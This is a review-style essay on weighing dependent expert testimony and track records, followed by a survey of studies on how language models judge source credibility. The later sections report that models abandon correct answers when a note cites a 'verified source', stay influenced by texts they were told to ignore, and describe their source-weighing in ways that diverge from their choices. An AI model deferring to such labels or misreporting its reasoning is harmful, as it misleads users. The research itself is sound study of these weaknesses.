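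Coady's argument is most attractive for a field like climate science. In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) accepts that climate scientists' agreement would be a reason to believe them even if most of them relied on a few colleagues, because they can tell which colleagues are competent. Coady also claims that rumours generally become more credible as they spread, because people filter out implausible ones before passing them on. Alexandra rejects this claim. People who share false beliefs find false rumours plausible, which is how the blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes, flourished in medieval Europe. Workplace rumours, however, tend to be accurate, partly because colleagues have a stake in the truth and some of them know the facts.

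Members of an unsettled field know a great deal about each other's competence, but each camp also finds its own leaders plausible. If people join a camp because they already like its conclusion, the camp's size is weak evidence of how good its leaders are.

### Dependence without contact

Two people's judgments can be dependent even if the two have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, while one person, Dawn, uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, Barnett thinks an outsider should consider both answers equally likely. Once one person has applied the strut method, everyone else who uses it is certain to reach the same verdict, even if each of them discovered the method alone.

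Laboratories that use the same instrument or statistical procedure are not fully independent of each other. Repeating the work protects against a careless technician but not against a fault in the method. An assistant that traces citations will miss this dependence, because the papers need not cite each other.

Barnett gives the example of a person who polls three friends and adopts the majority answer. This person may well be more reliable than any of the friends, but their answer adds no information for someone who has already heard all three. A review article that only tallies published findings likewise adds nothing for an assistant that has read them, but a review whose author rechecked the original analyses does add information.

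Independence among experts does not always make their agreement better evidence. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) examines a purported proof by Finnur Dellsén that agreement is better evidence when the experts are more autonomous. Other things being equal, experts who depend on each other agree more often, and the extra agreement could be on true hypotheses or false ones. Dellsén assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree when the hypothesis is true, so all the extra agreement is on false hypotheses. Wright shows that the result reverses if the groups are instead equally likely to agree when the hypothesis is false.

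Mathematicians are a plausible case of good dependence. If they accept a theorem when a colleague shows them a valid proof and reject it when the proof is flawed, their opinions depend heavily on each other, but their agreement is still excellent evidence. Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because experts who use their own critical abilities are more likely to catch an error. Goldman's fraction also measures whether an expert would catch an error, since it depends on whether Y would have stopped agreeing if X had been wrong.

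### The twelve documents in numbers

Of the twelve documents, nine were papers that relied on one early result, two were failed replications, and one was a specialist's critique of the original experiment. This example starts with even prior odds and uses a likelihood ratio of 3 for the early result, 1/4 for each failed replication and 1/2 for the critique. These ratios are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, which would depend on the quality of each study.

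The two replications and the critique together multiply the odds by 1/32. An assistant that treats the nine supporters as independent results multiplies by 3 nine times, which gives 19,683/32, or about 615 to 1 in favour of the mechanism. An assistant that reads the same documents but counts the supporters as one source multiplies by 3 once and gets odds of 3 to 32, a probability of about 9%.

Other assumptions give answers in between:

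| How the evidence counts | Odds for the mechanism | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent positive results | 615 to 1 | 99.8% |
| One positive result, which nine authors took on trust | 3 to 32 | 9% |
| One positive result, and each author's scrutiny adds a factor of 1.1 | about 7 to 32 | 18% |
| One positive result, and each author's scrutiny adds a factor of 1.3 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
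| One positive result taken on trust, and two replications that share a method and count as one | 3 to 8 | 27% |

The row with a factor of 1.3 suggests that tracing claims to their origin doesn't settle the matter. An author's scrutiny has a factor of 1.3 if the author would have relied on a sound result 65% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. Such an author is only slightly able to tell good work from bad, yet nine of them together bring the odds back to even. Multiplying the nine factors assumes that the authors looked for different faults. If they all made the same routine checks, a flaw that one of them missed was probably missed by the rest, and the nine together should count for little more than one.

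The critique fits the scheme badly. If the specialist is right, the early result doesn't favour the mechanism over its rival, so that result's ratio should be 1 instead of 3, and the critique needs no separate factor. The replications alone then give odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of 6%. If the specialist is wrong, the early result keeps its ratio of 3 and the odds are 3 to 16, or 16%. The 9% from the simple calculation lies between these, so the shortcut introduces little error here.

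An answer of 615 to 1 can't be justified on any reading of the case, because there was only ever one experiment in favour. The 9% is right only if the nine authors took that experiment on trust. It would take an experiment to find out which figure a language model comes closer to when it reads such a set of documents.

### Counting partly dependent opinions

Statisticians have a simple way to discount opinions that are partly dependent. Take n estimates that are equally accurate, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging them is then as good as averaging a smaller number of independent estimates:

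effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging opinions tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones. The number of independent opinions that n opinions are equivalent to therefore depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. It is n when ρ is 0, falls to one when ρ is 1, and can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, collecting more opinions hardly helps, since ten count as about 1.8 independent ones and a thousand still count as less than two.

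As a rough guide, the effective number can replace the nine in the calculation above. At a correlation of 0.5, the nine supporters count as 1.8 results, and the mechanism has a probability of about 18%. At a correlation of 0.25, they count as three results, and the probability is 46%.

ρ is hard to estimate because it describes errors, not opinions. Two competent people will often agree because both are right. Barnett points out that if each is right five times in six, they must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if neither has influenced the other. Separating shared error from shared competence requires the correct answers, which nobody has in an unsettled field. An assistant can only guess at ρ from shared data, methods and authors, so it would do better to report a range of probabilities than a single figure.

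The value of a rule such as "believe the majority" also depends on how a community shares information. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, modelled researchers who each test one pill and have to ask others about the rest. Those who study the same pill can share data, but specialists in different pills can only exchange verdicts. Mayo-Wilson compared six simple rules, including believing the majority, believing an expert and believing the majority of experts. The rules' reliability depended strongly on miscommunication and on whether researchers talked to people outside their specialty, and the two factors interacted. An assistant therefore can't assume that a rule that works in one field will work in another.

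### Scoring experts on past answers

A track record avoids some of these problems because it shows how often an expert has been right, and using it doesn't require knowing how the expert thinks. Goldman recommended track records but conceded that they provide no algorithm for resolving every dispute. In *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, Herrmann (2022) responds to that remark by offering the novice a family of algorithms from machine learning.

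The method is called prediction with expert advice. *How to Use Expert Advice*, an influential early paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, treats as an "expert" any strategy that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. The novice starts by giving every expert the same weight. For each question, the novice hears all the predictions, uses their weighted average as the forecast, and then learns the answer. Each expert's loss is, for instance, the gap between the probability they stated and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The novice then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that sets how heavily errors count.

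Suppose η is 1, one expert gives an event a 90% chance, and another gives it 30%. The event happens, so their losses are 0.1 and 0.7. Their weights fall to 0.90 and 0.50, which gives the first expert 65% of the total weight in the next forecast. The novice never has to choose between them. Herrmann acknowledges that this approach in a sense answers Goldman's question by changing it.

The method comes with a guarantee. The novice's regret is the amount by which the novice's total loss exceeds that of the best expert. With N experts, T questions, losses between 0 and 1, and η chosen to suit T, the regret is at most:

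√(T ln N / 2)

Dividing by T gives the regret per question. For ten experts, it is at most about 0.24 after 20 questions and 0.05 after 500. Anyone can hold their loss to 0.5 per question by always answering "50%", so a guarantee of 0.24 is weak, while one of 0.05 is useful. These are worst-case limits, and Herrmann expects regret to be lower on real sequences. The method needs many questions with known answers, but it can handle many experts. With a thousand experts instead of ten, the limit after 500 questions rises only to about 0.08.

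The guarantee holds even if some of the experts are copies of each other, which is an advantage over counting opinions. But it takes time to have an effect. If nine of ten experts copy one another, they begin with 90% of the weight, just as they would in a vote. If the tenth expert does better by 0.2 on every question and η is 0.5, that expert needs 22 scored answers to match the combined weight of the other nine.

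Herrmann says the method requires that the novice can check the outcomes, that there is a sequence of questions, and that the experts all state their predictions beforehand. A tool can let a novice check more outcomes. For example, someone who can't solve a mathematical problem can still score two mathematicians if a reliable computer verifies their answers. Herrmann also recommends the method to policymakers in divided societies, because any faction that really believes its own experts predict better should welcome it. However, the method's guarantee is relative to the best available expert, so if all the experts are bad, the novice's forecasts may be too.

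### When experts follow the record

Track records can do harm if the experts themselves use them to decide whom to believe. In *Track Records*, Huang tested this with a simulated community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. The coin's chance of landing heads is one of six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their beliefs, some more accurately than others. Each then combines their revised beliefs with the average opinion of the colleagues who have the best records. The scientists differ in how much they rely on colleagues and in how many they consult, from the top 5% to the top half.

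In Huang's model, the records are as good as they could be, because every scientist sees all the others' past predictions, correctly scored after every toss. In a comparison version, the scientists rank each other the same way but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. Huang averaged 600 runs of each version, with 100 steps per run.

The scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate on average than those who worked alone. The community also became worse at recognising its experts, as a scientist's standing became a much weaker guide to the accuracy of their beliefs. Early on, some scientists have good records through luck, others adopt their opinions, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. After that, longer records don't help, because coin tosses can barely distinguish someone who puts the chance of heads at 0.70 from someone who puts it at 0.72.

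Luck strongly affects short track records. If ten forecasters guess independently at ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets eight or more right.

Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone, their accuracy improved greatly once they began. Their ability to recognise experts matched that of the comparison group at first, then declined as opinions converged. When half of the scientists picked their informants at random, accuracy and the ability to recognise experts both improved, but accuracy improved much less than it did with waiting. Neither remedy is easy to apply. Waiting is expensive because research data are expensive, and individual scientists have no reason to consult colleagues with poor records just to benefit the community.

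A similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman had a much better outcome, in which the reliable agents studied the world and the unreliable ones learned to consult them. Huang attributes the difference partly to how fast the agents learn. Bruner and Holman's agents learn only from the people they consult and change their habits slowly, so they explore for a long time before their habits settle. Unlike Huang's scientists, they can also learn how many people to consult.

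Huang's and Herrmann's findings are compatible. Herrmann's novice is outside the field, and the experts don't change their minds when the novice reweights them. The novice also only has to come close to the best expert, while Huang measures the accuracy of the whole community. An assistant that scores researchers for a lay reader is like Herrmann's novice. But if researchers used its rankings to decide whom to believe, it could contribute to the convergence that Huang describes.

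### Why unsettled fields supply few scores

For ten experts, the guarantee reaches 0.05 per question after about 460 answers. Weather forecasters, whose predictions are scored daily, would get there in 15 months. A field that settled five questions a year on which all ten had made predictions would take 92 years. Telling two experts apart is also slow. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, it takes about 180 questions for the expected gap between them to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

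Some disputes would never produce a useful score. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality make the same predictions for ordinary experiments. Each experiment therefore gives them the same loss and multiplies their weights by the same number, so their relative weights don't change. In other disputes, the experts make different predictions but can't agree afterwards on what happened, as with deaths in the 2008 recession.

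The existing answers may also be unrepresentative. Huang notes that a top scientist may work only on very hard questions and so have a worse record than a weaker colleague. Experts may also publicise their controversial beliefs more often than the ones everybody accepts, so their public record would understate how good their judgement is.

The best hope is to score experts' predictions on the smaller questions that come up during a dispute, such as whether a particular result will replicate. In the twelve-document case, suppose a supporter of the mechanism had given each replication an 80% chance of success and the critic had given each 30%. Both replications failed, so with η at 1 the critic would now have 73% of the weight. That is only a small reason to listen to the critic. With two experts and two questions, even the best choice of η guarantees only that the novice's regret will be at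 most 0.42 per question, which is hardly better than no guarantee.

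## How language models rate the credibility of a source

An assistant that can't score experts on their past answers still has to decide how believable each source is. For more than seventy years, psychologists have studied how people make this judgment. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert draw on that research to design tests for language models. One of the oldest studies they cite, by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss in 1951, found that Americans considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on the subject of atomic submarines.

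In 1999 B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng distinguished presumed credibility from reputed credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, as when someone trusts a birth registry because registries are usually accurate. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report about a particular source, as when someone trusts a paper because 1,000 others cite it. In both examples, the person hasn't checked whether the source was right before.

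### Which kinds of source models favour

A model's memory of real sources and facts would affect its answers, so Schuster and colleagues invented both. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, with each pair conflicting on a single fact. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. Each table can name a source, which is a newspaper, a private person, a social media user or a government body such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families.

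The model has to choose answer A or answer B. The measure compares the probability it gives to A with and without named sources:

preference for A's source = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

A model might give the 1986 date a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when the 1986 table is attributed to the registry and the 1987 table to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because many models tend to pick the first or the second table regardless of content.

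Every model's preferences formed a consistent ranking, with no cycles in which A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with private people and social media users at the bottom. Rewording the prompt did not change this order.

Among sources of the same kind, all the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, so large numbers alone did not cause it. Most models only slightly favoured people with academic titles, such as "Prof. Evan Mason", over people without them, such as "Mr. Jared Baker", whereas studies of people have found that titles clearly help. But a professor has no special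 knowledge of Sarah Kim's date of birth, which a registry would have on record, so the models may have been right to give the title little weight here. They might give it more weight on a scientific question.

In a further test, the models could also reply that the question can't be answered. Most models rarely did, even though nothing in the tables could settle the conflict. OLMo-2 32B gave that reply a probability of 0.2%, with or without named sources. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% without named sources and 46% with them. An assistant built on a model like OLMo-2 32B would probably pick a side in a dispute it can't resolve.

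### Stated ratings and actual choices

Schuster and colleagues also asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, across 15 kinds of comparison, giving 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference matched the one the model showed when resolving conflicts, but was stronger. In 38, about one in five, the two preferences were opposite. For example, Gemma-3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

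*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with real sources. The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, pairs of articles that had the same meaning but different source labels, and asked which article was better. A model that keeps choosing the same label prefers that source, since the content gives it no reason to choose. How closely these choices matched the models' direct rankings of the sources varied widely. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but its choices between articles favoured those with more.

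An assistant's account of how it weighed its sources is therefore weak evidence of how it did so. Instructions may also fail to correct how a model weighs sources. Khan and colleagues gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the bias, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

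### How accurate the ratings are

Favouring some sources helps only if they are the more reliable ones. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B classify 2,302 news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their home pages. They compared the results with professional ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which assess outlets against set criteria.

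GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rejected a third of the reliable ones. The models agreed least on outlets with a medium rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. All three rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets.

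The researchers also asked the models for keywords to explain each verdict. Typical keywords were "neutral tone" and "transparency" for reliable outlets, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. These three models are old now, but the cues would be of little use to any model in an unsettled field, because rival groups of scientists all write in a neutral tone.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3, to score the authority of 10,000 web domains. It compared their scores with PageRank, which ranks a site highly if many other well-linked sites link to it. When the models were given only the domain names, the best method for each model reached a correlation of between 0.66 and 0.75. Adding text from the pages usually lowered the correlation. For example, it fell from 0.67 to 0.29 when Qwen3-8B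 scored domains in lists. The models evidently recognised well-known names and did not infer a site's standing from its writing.

Yao and colleagues also had models filter web pages by authority before answering 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs. The filtering made the answers more accurate, but these questions have known answers. In an unsettled field, the same filter would remove pages by little-known dissenters whether or not their arguments were good.

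### Reliability that models recognise but don't use

A model can go wrong by misjudging a source or by failing to act on a correct judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Learn2Discern that separates the two errors. The model first answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans held some opinion in 1973. It then answers again after being told that a certain news site gives a certain figure, which is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 news sites are real and vary in popularity and reliability.

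The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between how much a model changes its answer and how reliable the site is. A score of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always cause larger changes, and 0 would mean that reliability makes no difference. The 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5 and including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 0.02 and 0.06. The size of a change also depends on the question and on how wrong the claim is, so a matched comparison is easier to interpret. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable site caused the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, but both effects were small.

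To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before reconsidering their answers. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ones, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many sites. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models only partly followed those ratings. Together, these two errors left a correlation of 0.09 between the changes and the sites' actual reliability. This was still higher than without the ratings, so asking an assistant to rate its sources first is an easy step that helps a little.

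Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at using the source's reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model check a claim, while judging a source requires knowledge about it that training may not supply. They also found that models used outside information best on question sets where their own first answers were already accurate. This is a problem in unsettled fields, where a model has the least knowledge of its own to check a claim against.

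*The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar failure in summaries. It gave models two sources, one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia and the other from Reddit, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. A second model judged that the Reddit text had still influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. Instructing a model to ignore a text in its prompt may therefore not be enough, and it is probably safer to remove the text before the model writes.

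These results seem to conflict with those of Schuster and colleagues, whose models responded consistently to the source. But Schuster's models had no prior knowledge of the invented facts, saw both claims side by side, and chose between very different kinds of sources, whereas Learn2Discern uses only news sites and compares one claim with the model's own estimate. Models may well be able to tell a civil registry from an anonymous account but hardly able to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. An assistant reading research on a disputed question mostly needs to make the finer distinction, because nearly all its sources are papers by researchers.

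### Sources labelled as verified

A label such as "verified" can influence a model's answers much more than a real reputation can. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note attributing a different, incorrect answer to "the verified source". Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Qwen3.5-27B, abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. Kumar and Chopra also gave the five open models notes of varying strength. A hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified" had the most.

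In Learn2Discern, GPT-5 changed only 8% of its correct answers when a real news site contradicted them. In a different test, the later GPT-5.4 changed at least 45% when the contradiction came from an unnamed source described as "verified". The two tests use different questions and wording, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that the word "verified" can influence a model more than any information it has about a real publisher.

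A model that starts with the right answer can still be right to defer to a source. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and a source that is right 95% of the time gives the only other possible answer. By Bayes's rule, the odds on the model's answer fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, so the model should switch. The mistake in Kumar and Chopra's experiment was to treat the word "verified" as evidence that a check had taken place. Web pages and the software that passes search results to a model can both describe themselves as verified, peer-reviewed or evidence-based without any check.

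Kumar and Chopra also compared the verified source with a user who claims to be a domain expert and gives the same wrong answer. Most models followed the source more often than the user. To see whether the two kinds of deference have the same cause, the researchers measured how endorsement by a source or a user changed a model's internal activity, then removed each change while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing the change linked to sources cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the one linked to users cut it by at most 11. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as likely to follow a misleading source. Assistants constantly need to learn from correct sources, but Kumar and Chopra did not test whether a model can still do so after the change linked to sources is removed.

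### Learning trust from a supplied record

An assistant could judge sources by how often they have been right instead of by their labels. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models learn to do this. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B two peer models' answers to five earlier questions and to a new maths or programming problem. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the small models with rewards for correct final answers, then swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record got the new problem wrong.

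When the small models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy hardly changed, even though a model that relied on the peers' record would now nearly always fail. Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% in maths and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% in programming. The models had learned to compare the two answers and mostly ignored which peer gave each one.

Ignoring a source's record is sensible when a reader can recognise a correct argument. When both peers were wrong, the models' accuracy fell to between 20% and 49%, so they recognised a correct argument far more often than they could find the answer alone. Ignoring the record would do more harm in an unsettled field, where a model may not recognise the correct argument.

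Zhou and colleagues improved models' performance by splitting the task in two. The model first sees only the peers' record and writes an assessment of each peer. It then gets its assessment, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the record. Even with no extra training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B from 50% to 75.7% on programming problems when it saw the peers' answers without their reasoning. Frontier models came close to 100% with the full method. But the tests included a peer who was always right, which made that peer easy to identify, and no real expert has such a record.

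In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) uses a less extreme record. Two people in an invented village forecast the river level each week, and a log shows every forecast beside the outcome. One is right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The model then rates, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim is to be true when one of them endorses it. The claims include new forecasts and explanations of village events, such as that goat pens caused a summer fever or that spirits of the burial ground did.

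The table gives the number of points by which a model's rating was higher when the better forecaster endorsed the claim:

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

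All six models used forecasters' track records to judge new forecasts, but to different degrees. If both outcomes start out equally likely, a model that takes the records at face value would believe the better forecaster 90% of the time and the other 50%, a difference of 40 points. The difference was close to 40 points for Qwen and Sonnet, but less than 20 points for GPT-5 and Llama.

The second column shows a more worrying result. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the river record about as much weight on the causes of fevers and other events as on the river itself, though someone who can predict the water level may know nothing about disease. There is no agreed figure for how much success on one question should carry over to another, but it should rarely carry over in full.

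The models gave the better forecaster hardly any extra credit for spiritual explanations, possibly because they treated these as nearly impossible to begin with. Guan checked this by setting the prompt in a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings. The gap in credit between natural and spiritual explanations remained in Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek but closed in Qwen, while Llama's ratings again depended little on the record for either kind. In the original setting, when the better forecaster attributed their success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, their advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points, although the log was the same.

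### From outlets to individual scientists

Journals are the closest scientific equivalent to news outlets. Khan and colleagues tested models' preferences among journals using pairs of equivalent papers. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they took the subject into account. They chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a citation measure based on the last five years of articles. Some prestigious general journals, such as *PNAS*, ranked highly for every subject. The tests covered fairly small models, and the preferences were weaker for journals than for news outlets.

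The tests on individuals are less direct. The people in *AuthorityBench* were basketball players, and Yao and colleagues measured their authority by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about them. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to seven models that process images as well as text. The outlet's name, logo or web address could override the evidence in the article, but a named author could not. But they mainly asked the models whether the article came from a credible news source, which invites a judgement of the outlet rather than the author.

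In another of Guan's studies, a particle physicist and a spiritual leader endorsed the same vague New Age statements. People rated the statements as more credible when they came from the physicist. The six models usually rated them as more credible when they came from the spiritual leader, and did the opposite only when Guan rewrote the statements with terms such as "entropy", which made them no more meaningful. The models seem to have judged whether the vocabulary fit the speaker. This could help an assistant notice when a physicist makes claims about virology, but not judge which of two virologists has more expertise.

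Evidence on the effect of stated expertise is mixed. Kumar and Chopra cite work by Priyanka Mary Mammen and colleagues in which misleading endorsements became more persuasive as the endorser's stated level of expertise rose. They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues that found little effect from stated expertise alone. None of these experiments compared two named scientists with different records in the same field, as an assistant would have to do.

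Models may do worse at rating scientists than outlets. Rivals in an unsettled field usually hold similar posts and publish in similar journals, so a model can't tell them apart by a preference for one kind of source over another. It can still use popularity and prestige, which favour whoever is better known. A model also has far less training data about a researcher with a dozen papers than about Reuters. Credibility also varies by topic. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com is a better source on drugs than on films, and that no one has large-scale ratings by topic. Ratings of individual scientists would need much narrower topics.

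In the twelve-document case, a model with these preferences would probably give the specialist's critique a lot of weight if it appeared in a leading journal, and much less if the specialist had posted the same argument on a personal website.

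## What models do when repetition and authority conflict

When two sources contradict each other, language models tend to favour the one with higher standing. But a real search rarely returns just one source on each side. It may return one authoritative page and five weaker ones that agree with each other, and those five may have checked the claim separately or copied it from the same place. In the most controlled test so far, open models followed the claim that appeared more often in the prompt, even when it was repeated only because one source appeared twice. Newer models behave less uniformly.

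### Copies count for more than sources

Schuster and colleagues reused the invented facts and sources from their ranking of source types. In this test, a table from a government body, the top-ranked kind of source, gives one answer, and a table from a social media user gives another. The researchers then added support to the social media side in three ways and measured how far each addition moved the 13 models, on average:

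| Addition to the social media side | Users | Copies of the table | Mean shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second user with a separate, identical table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| A second user named above the same table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| The first user's table printed again | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

All 13 models ended up favouring the social media answer when the table appeared twice, but they kept favouring the government's answer when the table appeared once with two names above it.

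Printing a user's table again adds no evidence, yet it moved the models by 30 points. Adding a second user might add evidence, but it moved them by only 6.2 points when the table appeared once. When the table already appeared twice, a second user added 3.9 points, bringing the combined effect of the repeated table and second user to 33.9. The models may reasonably have read two names above one table as a joint statement and separate tables as separate reports. That might explain the gap between 6.2 and 33.9, but not why repeating one user's table had almost as much effect as adding a second user's report.

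Repetition shifted answers slightly less when a source was named than when neither side had one. But repeating a table with no source was usually enough to make models choose it over a table with a source.

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect, more for the reprinted table than for the second user, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking of sources. The instruction also depends on all copies naming their source, as they did here, because otherwise the model can't detect that two tables come from the same user.

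Training worked better. The researchers froze one copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, and trained another copy to answer prompts with a repeated table as the frozen copy answered them without the repeat. The training minimised this quantity:

0.2 × D(frozen without repeats, trained without repeats) + 0.8 × D(frozen without repeats, trained with repeats)

D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The part with the smaller weight preserves the model's other preferences. The training examples used newspapers and private people as sources, while the tests used governments and social media users. The researchers also prompted the trained model to consider credibility. When a government table competed with an unsourced one, repetition then shifted the answers by 9.6 points instead of 45.9, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for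 the government. When the government table competed with one from a social media user, the reduction was 78.3%, and the preference for the government grew slightly.

No one has to mark the copies for the trained model, but the researchers had to know which tables were copies to build the training examples. They used exact copies, so the training may not carry over to paraphrases. The training also made the model treat separate tables from two users more like a single table with two names above it. A model trained this way might therefore give too little weight to a second source that actually checked the claim.

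All 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to pick an answer without writing any reasoning first. Schuster and colleagues point out that ordinary software could have deleted the copies before the models read them, because the copies were identical. Papers that repeat an earlier result usually word it differently, which makes them much harder to filter.

### Familiar statements

People also believe repeated claims more readily, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements, true or false, as more valid than new ones. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source.

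Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models for the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. In separate runs, the model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on how true, important, interesting or positive they were. The last three ratings matter because familiarity can make people like something more without changing what they believe about it.

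The four models responded differently to repeated statements. Gemma-3-4B rated them as truer, and the effect was specific to truth. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on everything. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly higher for truth but lower on other ratings. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, and its responses were mildly sceptical of repeated content. In the first three models, truth ratings rose more for statements that the model had rated as less true when they were new.

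The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were among Schuster's 13, all of which switched sides when a table appeared twice. Their truth ratings moved much less consistently, perhaps because Bouleimen's feeds contained no competing answer. A model may use repetition to choose between two claims without rating a repeated claim as much more credible when it stands alone. So GPT-5-nano's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how that model would handle a dispute.

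### Paraphrases and separate documents

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used material closer to what a search returns. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine paragraphs from the web for each. Naphade recorded a model's answer without any documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. These were distinct documents in one condition and rewordings of a single document in the other.

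Rewordings reversed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. The rate was 6 to 12 percentage points higher for rewordings in each of the four models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and a Gemini 2.5 model). But when a model changed its answer, it needed fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than rewordings (1.7 to 2.2). Distinct documents had more effect when the prompt contained only one or two documents, and rewordings overtook them as more were added.

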